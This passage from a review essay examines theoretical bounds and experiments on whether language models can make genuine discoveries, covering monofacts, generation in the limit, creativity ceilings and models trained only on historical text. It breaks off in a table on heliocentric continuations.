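With a monofact share of 15% and β at 0.2, the ceiling is 3% if the two error terms are left out. There is also a lower bound, which depends on leakage, the fraction of a model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier:

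expected probability of a discovery ≥ α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact share − miscalibration − error terms)

If half of the unseen statements leak and the error terms are again negligible, the floor is 0.075%, one fortieth of the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to each sample, so even with a low ceiling, a model could make a discovery over many samples. If a model had a 3% chance of making a discovery each time, 100 independent samples would include at least one discovery about 95% of the time, though someone would still have to find it among the errors.

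### What the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling is low only for a model that is close to calibrated. In the example, a miscalibration of 0.5 would raise it from 3% to 13%. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining can make models less calibrated, and reproduce a chart showing this for GPT-4. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to models that have had a lot of reward training.

Calibration compares the model with the source on groups of statements to which the model gives equal or similar probability. The proof also requires that no group contain both a frontier candidate and a statement from the training text. This is easy to satisfy with narrow groups, but a calibrated model then has to match the source's probability for almost every individual statement. Wider groups make calibration easier, but the theorem then excludes any model that gives a good conjecture about the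 same probability as a fact from its training text, as one might expect a model with good scientific judgment to do.

Finally, β must be less than one, so the frontier excludes anything that the training data already settles. A theorem that follows from well-known axioms is certain given those axioms, however hard the proof is to find. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (a famous claim about polynomials) that AI helped find in 2026. Anyone can verify it by calculation. In Kalai and Vempala's terms it is a systematic fact, and the number of monofacts does not limit such discoveries. The theory is better suited to questions that the available evidence leaves open, such as whether an untested compound is stable.

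### Materials and DNA

To test whether monofacts lead to discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data from the Materials Project, a public database. Each problem named the chemical elements in a material, listed some of its properties and described the geometry of its crystal without identifying the atoms. The model had to give the exact formula. The training data came from the November 2024 version of the database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

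An example counted as a monofact if no other training example used the same set of elements. The team built equal-sized training sets with monofact shares from 0% to 100%. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. The table shows the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts.

| Monofact share | With crystal geometry | Without |
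|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The gain was about as large without the crystal geometry, so clues in the geometry can't explain it.

In the genomics task, the model was given a 200-base DNA sequence and had to find the one edit that would change its regulatory activity by stated amounts in three types of human cell. Here an example was a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped it by more than 150 bases. The discovery rate again rose with the monofact share for both models.

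Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer on the materials task raised its discovery rate at every monofact share, but the advantage of monofacts remained. Training three or five times on the same reasoning examples removed that advantage. In those runs, calibration error grew with the monofact share, which should weaken the effect according to the theory. Genomics monofacts also tended to help with materials when the training data included both subjects, but not when it contained only genomics.

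To test whether monofacts help simply by making the training data more varied, the team fixed the number of element sets at 5,000 in 10,000 examples and varied the monofact share from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the monofact share. But raising the share also means that the remaining sets are repeated more often. Every set has two examples at 0%, while at 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. Some of the gain could come from the sets with six.

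The experiments also fit the theory less closely than the rising discovery rates suggest. In the theory, the monofact share indicates how much of the source is still unseen. In the experiments, the team set this share by choosing which examples to include, which could not change how many materials remained to be discovered. On unseen materials from the 2024 data, discoveries and errors both rose with the monofact share, as predicted. On the later materials, about 98% to 99% of the model's output was already new at every monofact share, so that proportion could hardly rise. Instead, at higher monofact shares, discoveries replaced some of the errors. This result is more useful than the predicted one, but the bounds don't explain it.

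"Discovery" also has a narrow meaning here, because the model had to recover an answer that other people had recorded, from a prompt that named the elements. A different material that met all the requirements would have counted as an error.

### Generation in the limit

Another line of theory uses a game instead of probabilities. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit*, an opponent secretly picks a language from an infinite list that the learner knows. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. After each, the learner tries to output a new string from the language, but gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

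In 1967, Mark Gold proved that in general no learner in such a game can be sure of eventually naming the right language. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can always reach a point after which every string it outputs is new and valid.

Suppose the list consists of all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on, and the secret language is the even numbers. The opponent has revealed 4, 12 and 20. A learner that picks the first candidate that fits these examples will choose all whole numbers. The opponent reveals only even numbers, which can never rule out this choice, so the learner might output odd numbers for ever. A safer learner chooses the multiples of 4, which also fit, and outputs 28, which is valid under all three remaining candidates. If the opponent later reveals 6, this learner switches to the even numbers.

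In general, the learner looks for a candidate that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. After enough examples, the true language meets this condition. Any candidate later on the list that also meets it lies inside the true language, so the learner can safely output its strings.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's bound, because the learner has a list of candidates guaranteed to include the right one and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. Unseen strings are therefore not all equally likely to be valid. In science, such a list would have to include the correct theory before anyone had found it. There is also no general limit on how many mistakes the learner makes before it stops making them, and it has no way to detect that it has made its last one.

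### Validity and breadth

The safe learner produces only valid strings, but it may miss much of the language. If the secret language had been all whole numbers, the learner could have kept listing multiples of 4 for as long as the opponent revealed nothing else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of what it should. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines whether a learner can avoid invalid strings and still cover all the unseen valid ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise the answer by saying that, for many collections of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either hallucinate or miss part of the valid range.

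Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that a learner that eventually stops making mistakes can still produce at least half of the language, according to *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026). No learner can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal strings before the learner produces them, and revealed strings no longer count as new. If the opponent only ever reveals a share d of the language, the guarantee falls to d/2.

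Strauss and colleagues let the learner make infinitely many mistakes, as long as the share of invalid outputs tends to zero. Their learner usually chooses safe outputs, but at increasingly rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, it outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. It therefore eventually produces every valid string that the opponent never reveals. If the share of the language that the opponent reveals settles at d, the learner covers at least the larger of 1 − d and d/3. When the opponent reveals only 10% of the language, the guarantee rises from 5% to 90%. The new guarantee is better whenever d is below two thirds. If the opponent reveals everything, allowing mistakes brings no benefit, and one half remains the best possible guarantee.

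This proves that hallucination can widen what a learner produces, but the method is to try every possible string in turn. The learner would reach the last of the 10^470 or so strings of 100 tokens at around step 2^(10^470). Exploring at every square-numbered step instead would still take about 10^940 steps. The learner also has no way to identify which of its exploratory strings were valid, so it would output a new theorem with no more confidence than gibberish.

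It is an open question whether more realistic learners can gain breadth by making more errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages allows exactly that combination and nothing better. But it does not establish when an algorithm can achieve more breadth with a higher error rate.

### Hallucination and creativity

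*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) suggests that hallucinations may be a source of creativity as well as a fault. This is at least partly right, since errors and discoveries both require a model to go beyond its training text. Any method that reduces errors by keeping a model close to that text is likely to reduce discoveries too. Miao and Kearns's repetition of examples probably works this way, although they did not measure discoveries.

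But errors aren't a source of discoveries just because both have the same requirement. Suppose two models each put 15% of their probability on the frontier, but the first picks a true candidate there 1% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time.

| Average chance that a candidate is true | Discoveries | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 14.85% |
| 20% | 3% | 12% |

The second model makes fewer errors and 20 times as many discoveries. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, discoveries also rose as errors fell for the later materials. Making a model choose more randomly could have the opposite effect if the extra probability goes mostly to the vast number of arbitrary statements outside the frontier.

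Experiments on creativity also suggest that reducing hallucination does not always make a model less creative. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compared several methods of reducing hallucination and found that some increased divergent creativity, the ability to come up with many different ideas, while others decreased it. Convergent creativity, the ability to find a single good solution, hardly changed. If hallucination were what made models creative, every method should have made them less creative.

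## Arguments that new ideas are out of reach

The bounds on discovery limit how many of a model's new statements are true. Some writers make the stronger claim that language models can't reach certain new ideas at all. Since softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, this must mean that a model would practically never produce these ideas, or would not pick them out from the bad ones if it did.

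### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Exploratory creativity finds something new within a fixed set of rules, such as an unnoticed consequence of an accepted theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as Lobachevsky and Bolyai did when they gave up one of Euclid's assumptions. One could also say that they explored a larger space of possible geometries, because the line between exploring and transforming depends on which rules one takes as fixed.

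Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new in history. *Creative Priming* (2026) studies only the first kind in language models, because historical novelty is nearly impossible to confirm outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. Most arguments about the limits of models concern historical novelty.

### A ceiling of one quarter

In November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, published a calculation of how creative a language model can be. Dolan (2025) sets out the reasoning in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*:

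1. Creativity is effectiveness multiplied by novelty, each measured from 0 to 1.
2. A model's choice of word is effective to the extent that the word is probable in its context.
3. The novelty of a choice is one minus its effectiveness.
4. So creativity equals E × (1 − E), where E is effectiveness, and cannot exceed 0.25.

Cropley scores the creativity of a language model's continuation as its effectiveness, E, multiplied by its novelty, 1 − E. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" is effective but not novel, while "growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. The score is highest, at 0.25, when E is 0.5. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, and concludes in a University of South Australia press release (2025) that a language model "will always produce something average".

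The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises concern single words, and people judge whole texts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%. The novelty of each token is only 1%. The whole text has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so its novelty is 99.996% and its effectiveness is practically zero. Applied to whole texts, the formula would give every long answer an effectiveness near zero, including correct proofs and working programs.

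Averaging over the tokens doesn't solve this. If one of the 1,000 tokens introduced the idea on which everything else depended and had a probability of 0.1%, the geometric mean of the probabilities would fall only from 99% to 98.3%.

The comparison with people is also unfair. The product E × (1 − E) is at most 0.25 for any number E, so scoring human authors by the probability of their words would give the same ceiling. Cropley's levels of human achievement come from a different scale, on which a work can be both highly original and highly effective.

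The argument's main weakness is its assumption that effectiveness is the same as probability. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular valid proof, the proof is almost maximally novel by Cropley's measure but still valid, and a checker such as Lean can pick it out from the failures. James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, makes a similar point in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, describing creativity as generation plus selection. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) also multiplies novelty by quality, but it scores the two separately, so the formula does not cap the product below 1.

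The measured trade-off between novelty and effectiveness is much weaker than the one Cropley assumes. If novelty were exactly one minus effectiveness, the correlation would be −1. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a correlation of −0.49 between ratings of originality and usefulness in a test of finding unusual uses for ordinary objects, so each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

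In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in fiction. They asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages from the *New Yorker* and in passages on the same subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, suited its context and seemed original. The team then measured how improbable each expression's sequence of words was, given trillions of tokens of training text. More improbable expressions were more likely to be creative, but the writers still judged expressions in the most improbable quarter not creative about 91% of the time. About 25% of the creative expressions were less improbable than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words in a common order.

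The study does contain some evidence for Cropley. In the models' passages, more unusual expressions suited their context less well. For each standard deviation increase in improbability, the odds that an expression suited its context fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. In the human passages, they didn't fall at all. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the odds of a human author of producing a creative expression, though the team tested only five passages from each. These models were worse than people at being original and appropriate at once, but the difference between OLMo and OLMo-2 suggests that the size of the problem varies between models, which it wouldn't if the problem were a law of next-token prediction.

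*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, more modestly, that raising the temperature makes a model's output more diverse and less factually reliable. This reasonably describes one model sampled at random with nobody checking the results. It does not quantify the best output the model can produce, or what a better model could do at the same temperature.

Cropley's formula doesn't depend on how an idea arose, so it would limit all three of Boden's kinds of creativity equally. Even the joke about sneakers, which relies on an unexpected but fitting last word, could score at most 0.25.

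### Recombining what is already there

Another argument allows models any amount of combinational creativity but denies them anything more. It borrows the notion of a span from linear algebra. The span of a set of vectors is everything that one can make by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. Two arrows that lie flat on a table and point in different directions span the whole table top, but no combination of them points upwards. By analogy, the span of a set of ideas is everything that one can make by recombining them or their parts. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

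1. Each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the layer before, so whatever the network produces is a recombination of its training data.
2. People sometimes have ideas outside the span of all earlier ideas.
3. So people can reach ideas that neural networks cannot.

Defenders of the second premise point out that there was once no thought at all, so living things must have added to the span at some stage. A more recent example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. When Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children in 1977, the pupils knew at most a few hundred gestures they used at home. Within about ten years, they had created a language with its own grammar.

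Taken literally, the first premise is false, because each layer of a network applies a nonlinear function as well as multiplying and adding. If the layers only multiplied and added, any number of them would be equivalent to one, and the outputs would stay within a span. A common nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). No multiple of (1, −1) equals (1, 0), so this single step leaves the span.

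Taken loosely, the premise depends on what counts as a part. A new chess strategy recombines legal moves even if it doesn't recombine known strategies, and every English novel recombines 26 letters. If the parts are small enough, the span includes everything anyone could write, and human inventions are recombinations too. In the Live Science article, the consultant Iliya Rybchin makes this point about novelists and chefs.

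A defender can reply that searching through combinations of letters or sounds is hopeless, and that the Nicaraguan children can't have found their grammar that way. This is probably right, but it is a different claim, about whether a network can find a good combination among a vast number. That depends on how much probability its training has put on the promising ones, and the idea of a span gives no information about that.

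Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, bases his version of the argument on the structure a model learns. He pictures a model's knowledge as a manifold, a smooth surface inside a space with many more dimensions. A podcast summary, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), quotes him as saying that "right now these models navigate, they do not create". In *Language models* (2025), Misra predicts that a model trained only on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power, because it could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime.

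The 1915 cutoff is a poor choice because Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski presented space and time as a single spacetime in 1908, so both ideas could already be in the training texts. The experiment would have to use texts only up to 1904, or test whether the model can produce the curved spacetime of general relativity instead. People can test either version by training models on old texts, and the picture of a manifold doesn't settle the result in advance. A path along the manifold can also lead to an idea that nobody has had, and training on new results changes the weights and therefore the manifold itself.

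Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) try to make the boundary exact in *The Novelty Horizon*. They hold that language models fail at any task that requires at least one of the following:

- extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data
- causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain
- information from after the training data ends.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. On a line, it is the stretch between the lowest and highest values, so staying inside the hull generalises ordinary interpolation.

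In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun objected to this way of drawing the boundary, because in high dimensions almost every new point lies outside the hull. A simple bound shows why. If N points lie in a ball with d dimensions, their hull fills at most this share of the ball's volume:

N / 2^d

In two dimensions, the bound rules nothing out once there are four points. In 1,000 dimensions, the hull of even 10^15 points fills at most one part in 10^286 of the ball. Almost any new point in the ball is therefore outside the hull, including the many that a model handles well. If being outside the hull made a task impossible, models would fail at nearly everything.

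Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so a defender could argue that texts lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions and measure the hull there. The verdict on any particular idea would then depend on which surface the defender chose. Predictions also need not fail at the edge of the hull. A straight line fitted to measurements between 0 and 10 is correct at 20 if the real relationship is a straight line. Likewise, Othello-GPT predicted legal moves for boards that no legal game can reach, because it had learned something close to the rule.

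Kimuya and colleagues tested their idea on a short circuit whose voltage is limited by diodes. They compared real measurements with data from scripts that a language model wrote, first when given only the basic settings and then when given the full experimental procedure. The scripts produced unrealistic data in both cases. In a real circuit, separate sensors measure voltage and current, so the readings never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real measurements and about 5 × 10^-17 ohms, which is rounding error, in the model's data. With the full procedure, the model also kept every voltage below 0.3 volts and so missed the region where the diodes matter.

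This is a good reason not to accept invented measurements as evidence, but it has little to do with new ideas. A physicist who made up sensor readings would not be discovering anything either. The team also chose an experiment that met all three of their conditions, so the results can't show which one caused the failure. The third condition applies to people as well as models, since people don't know the results of future experiments either.

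In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) give a better account of what models might be missing. They argue that creative people are constrained by their understanding of a subject, which lets them dismiss most combinations without trying them, and that they use taste to choose among the rest. In their view, models can often recognise a good solution but produce mediocre ones when they start from scratch. External constraints make models more creative, but then the understanding comes from whoever supplied the constraints.

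If they are right, models are limited in which recombinations they try and keep, but no particular idea is out of reach. A Lean checker has no information about where interesting theorems might be found, so when a model finds one with its help, the model must have done at least part of the choosing.

All of these writers accept that language models are capable of combinational creativity. Misra also accepts that they can explore within an existing framework, and denies only that they can transform it. But the first condition of Kimuya and colleagues would also rule out much ordinary exploration.

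### The leap to a new premise

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that LLMs can't achieve transformational creativity in physics. He starts from a sketch in a 1952 letter by Einstein, which puts sense experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Scientists can deduce testable statements from the axioms, but they can't derive the axioms from experience by logic, so they have to jump to them.

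Zahavy describes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case and obtains a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it, such as rain when the lawn is wet. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The argument is then:

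1. A fundamental theory needs new axioms, and nobody can deduce axioms, because they are where deduction starts.
2. Induction can't supply them when the data fit the old theory.
3. Einstein found the central axiom of general relativity by imagining a physical experience.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.
5. So language models cannot make such jumps.

The history fits the second premise fairly well. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Einstein started from the thought that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, on the other hand, would see released objects drop to the floor, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration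 have the same local effects, which is the equivalence principle.

Zahavy thinks that a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also have avoided the mistake Einstein and Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these disagreed with Newton's in weak gravity. He even concedes that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. This concession weakens the second premise, because a contradiction between two successful theories can prompt a search for new axioms even if every measurement fits them.

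He suggests that models could gain the missing ability from simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift. He applies the argument about physical experience only to the physical sciences, and says the jump in mathematics would need a different sort of simulation.

Most published replies attack the premises about experience. Balani and Panda (2026) review them in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route that starts from special relativity and quantum field theory and treats gravity as the effect of a massless particle. This proves that nobody needs to imagine falling to arrive at general relativity, but not that anyone could have managed without the jump in 1915, when quantum field theory did not exist.

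Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body, but he makes an exception for what he calls identity abduction. This is when someone recognises that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram or an equation can be enough to reveal. Einstein's principle may be an example. The mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity acts on were separate quantities in Newton's theory, and experiments had shown them to be equal to within about one part in a billion. A reader of physics texts could notice this coincidence and ask whether the two are the same.

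Balani and Panda add a case of their own. In 1900, Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size

E = h × ν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. If high-frequency packets are large, a body at a given temperature can rarely supply one, and the total stays finite. Planck reached this idea through formal work on entropy, and no imagined bodily experience played a part.

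This works as a counterexample to Zahavy, but Balani and Panda's claim that there were no data to compress is less convincing. Planck found his radiation formula by induction, fitting it to new infrared measurements in October 1900. The leap came two months later, when he introduced the packets to explain why the formula worked.

Balani and Panda also propose another missing ingredient: a system must lose something when it makes a mistake. They argue that a model with fixed weights loses nothing by keeping a false rule. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as questions became harder, while the entropy of the models' outputs hardly changed. Those results suggest that the models did not detect their own errors, which is a real weakness. But the argument covers only models with fixed weights and no feedback. In reward training, a wrong answer changes the weights, and a model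 that works with a proof checker gets immediate feedback when a step fails. Whether either counts as a loss in Balani and Panda's physical sense is debatable, but either can make a model give up a rule.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models do not perform abduction. They say models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then choose the battery. In their view, it does this because people have written many such explanations, and it cannot check whether this one is true.

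Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which produces possible explanations, from strong abduction, which settles on the best one. They accept that models' outputs at least look like weak abduction, and that some of the hypotheses may be new and useful to a human researcher. They also accept that a model's hypothesis may be identical to a person's, although the process behind it differs. The question of which ideas a model can reach concerns the content of hypotheses, so Floridi and colleagues could be entirely right about the process even if no hypothesis is out of reach. Their argument would limit the ideas models can reach only if models could produce nothing but typical explanations for typical facts. They expect models to fail in truly novel situations, but the lack of genuine inference doesn't establish that prediction about performance. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes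 Zahavy's limit as still debated, since laboratory tests have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses by AI systems such as Co-Scientist.

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to measure part of the jump. They gave models incomplete tables to fill in, and chose conditions that ruled out the most natural answer. In the simplest problem, the model must describe a hidden set that connects one input to one output. With no other conditions, a set with one element is enough. The test then adds an operation on the set and limits the set to three elements. The operation must leave the element connected to the input in place, move at least one other element, and undo itself when repeated. The only solution is a set of three elements in which one stays in place and the other two swap. The model therefore has to invent two elements that appear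 nowhere in the data.

Without the extra conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. When the conditions were added, these three models gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Across all 14 models, only one of 13,300 answers under the extra conditions was the natural one. But avoiding the natural answer was not enough to give a correct one. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without reasoning first, broke at least one condition in nearly all their answers.

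So a model can abandon a strong default once it knows that the default is wrong. But Einstein had to suspect this himself and decide which conditions a better theory should meet. Shi and colleagues give the model the conditions and the form of the answer, and leave the rest of the jump to later work. Because exactly one structure satisfies the conditions, Zahavy could also classify the task as deduction, which he already believes models can do.

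The dispute is therefore mostly about choosing premises. The equivalence principle can be stated in one short sentence, and a model that sampled enough sentences about gravity would eventually write it. Zahavy could fairly reply that this would not be a discovery unless the model also identified the sentence as worth years of work. Einstein had no checker like Lean to make that judgment, because the decisive observations of starlight bending near the Sun came in 1919, four years after he finished the theory.

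### Training one token at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues raise doubts about the two kinds of creativity that the arguments about recombination and abduction mostly do not address. They argue that training on next tokens is a poor way to learn the sort of planning a person uses to write the joke about spies. The person thinks of "sneakers" first and then builds the question around it, although the word comes last in the text.

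Their simplest task, sibling discovery, imitates such wordplay. A hidden network links each parent to several children, and every training example lists two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to produce new triplets of the same form. The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children, which requires learning only which children belong to which parent. With 1,000 parents and 100 children each, the model would have 100,000 links to learn.

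Next-token training leads the model away from this method. When the model learns to predict the parent, both children are already in the text, so it only has to name the parent they share. This is easy and gives it no reason to choose the parent in advance. It must then learn to predict the second child from the first without having chosen a parent, which requires learning which children are siblings. There are about 10 million pairs of siblings, roughly 100 times the number of links.

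The other three tasks are harder to plan. In triangle discovery, the model must name three points that are all connected to one another in a network it has memorised. In circle construction and line construction, it must list, in scrambled order, connections that form a single circle or line. The team regards the first task and triangle discovery as simple forms of combinational creativity, and circle and line construction as simple forms of exploratory creativity. They left out transformational creativity. A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

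They compared ordinary training with two methods that predict many tokens together. In teacherless training, which they mixed with ordinary training, the model must predict the whole answer at once without seeing its earlier tokens, so it can't take the shortcut. A diffusion model starts with every token masked and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Adding teacherless training raised the scores of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly 5 on the two discovery tasks. Diffusion models scored up to 5 times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size. The models with ordinary training failed mostly by repeating their training examples, and seldom by writing nonsense.

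A third remedy, seed-conditioning, moves the randomness to the model's input. Each training example begins with a meaningless random string, and at test time the model gets new random strings. It then produces varied and original answers even with greedy decoding. Without the random strings, Gemma produced almost no new valid answers, even with random token sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed may let the model settle on one plan from the start, instead of keeping many open and choosing among them token by token. They say they don't know why the method works.

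These results do not put any idea out of reach. By the chain rule, next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over strings, including that of a perfect planner. The team found that next-token training needs more examples to learn the planner's distribution, and they expect the gap to shrink as the data grow. Teacherless training also helped their smallest models little or not at all. On a more realistic task, writing summaries, it made the larger GPT-2 models' output only slightly more varied.

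A model can also avoid the problem by writing down its plan. If the parent came first in each triplet, every token would be easy to predict from the ones before it. In the same way, a model that reasons before it answers can choose its punchline first. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length. They doubt that listing candidates one by one is efficient when there are a huge number, and in three of their four tasks no reordering of the tokens makes the answer easy. But a written plan can fix one choice at a time and discard those that fail, as people usually do when they write puzzles, instead of listing every candidate.

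## What models have produced beyond their training text

Misra predicted that a model trained on old physics would never derive relativity. Researchers can test this by training a model only on old text. Several groups have built such models, but so far they are weak. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test and need no special training text, because nobody has written down their answers. In open-ended writing, where no single answer is correct, researchers can measure how much models' answers differ from one another.

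### Models that have read only old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To find out how far later history departed from what talkie expected, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise in bits per byte:

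surprise = −log2(probability of the description) / (length of the description in bytes)

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Even a small rise in surprise means a large drop in probability. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description 2^10, or about 1,000, times less probable.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict descriptions of 2,344 events. The historical models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their training cutoffs. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, showed little change over time, which is evidence that recent events aren't simply harder for any model to predict. The historical models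 therefore lack something that modern ones have. But an unfamiliar name lowers the probability just as an unfamiliar idea does, and a low probability straight after a prompt doesn't show what a model could work out with more reasoning.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991. Each prompt contained example functions, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the historical models solved a few problems and slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

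The team suggests that talkie understood the idea of an inverse function. It may have, but a model that mostly copied the example and occasionally changed a symbol could also have found the answer within 100 attempts. The result better supports the more modest conclusion that a few examples can make a model that has never seen Python reasonably likely to produce correct Python.

Even that conclusion assumes that the training data contains no modern text, but some slipped in. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in when a library catalogue misdates a book or when an old book has a modern introduction. If a model trained on such data stated the equivalence principle, nobody could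 be sure that the principle wasn't in its training data.

Training a historical model to hold a conversation creates further risks, because developers usually use modern models for this step. Talkie's developers used Claude models to judge its replies and converse with it. Luo and colleagues instead took every reply from a text written before 1914 and allowed only words that appeared in the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

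### The general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues present this as the kind of question historical models could one day answer, but don't report trying it themselves. TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff suits the question well because it falls after special relativity and before the finished general theory.

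The model itself is much too weak, however. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, it scored 27.9%, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. Talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. Some of the gap comes from questions that assume later knowledge, but a model that scores this low on school science would almost certainly fail Hassabis's test. Both historical models also learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein published in German. A failure would reflect the model's size and training text, and would be very weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. A success would be much more informative, provided that the training text contained no leaks.

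De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tested an easier case, the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred cosmos. This required few new concepts, because astronomers already had the concepts of planets, orbits and the Sun and only needed to rearrange them. He trained a 110-million-parameter model on general English text with astronomy filtered out, then trained a copy further on pre-Copernican works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Each model wrote 1,680 continuations of unfinished sentences in an old-fashioned style, such as one that began to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Another language model classified the results.

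| Share of continuations | General text only | With old astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Favour an Earth-centred cosmos | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Take no clear position | 41% | 54% |

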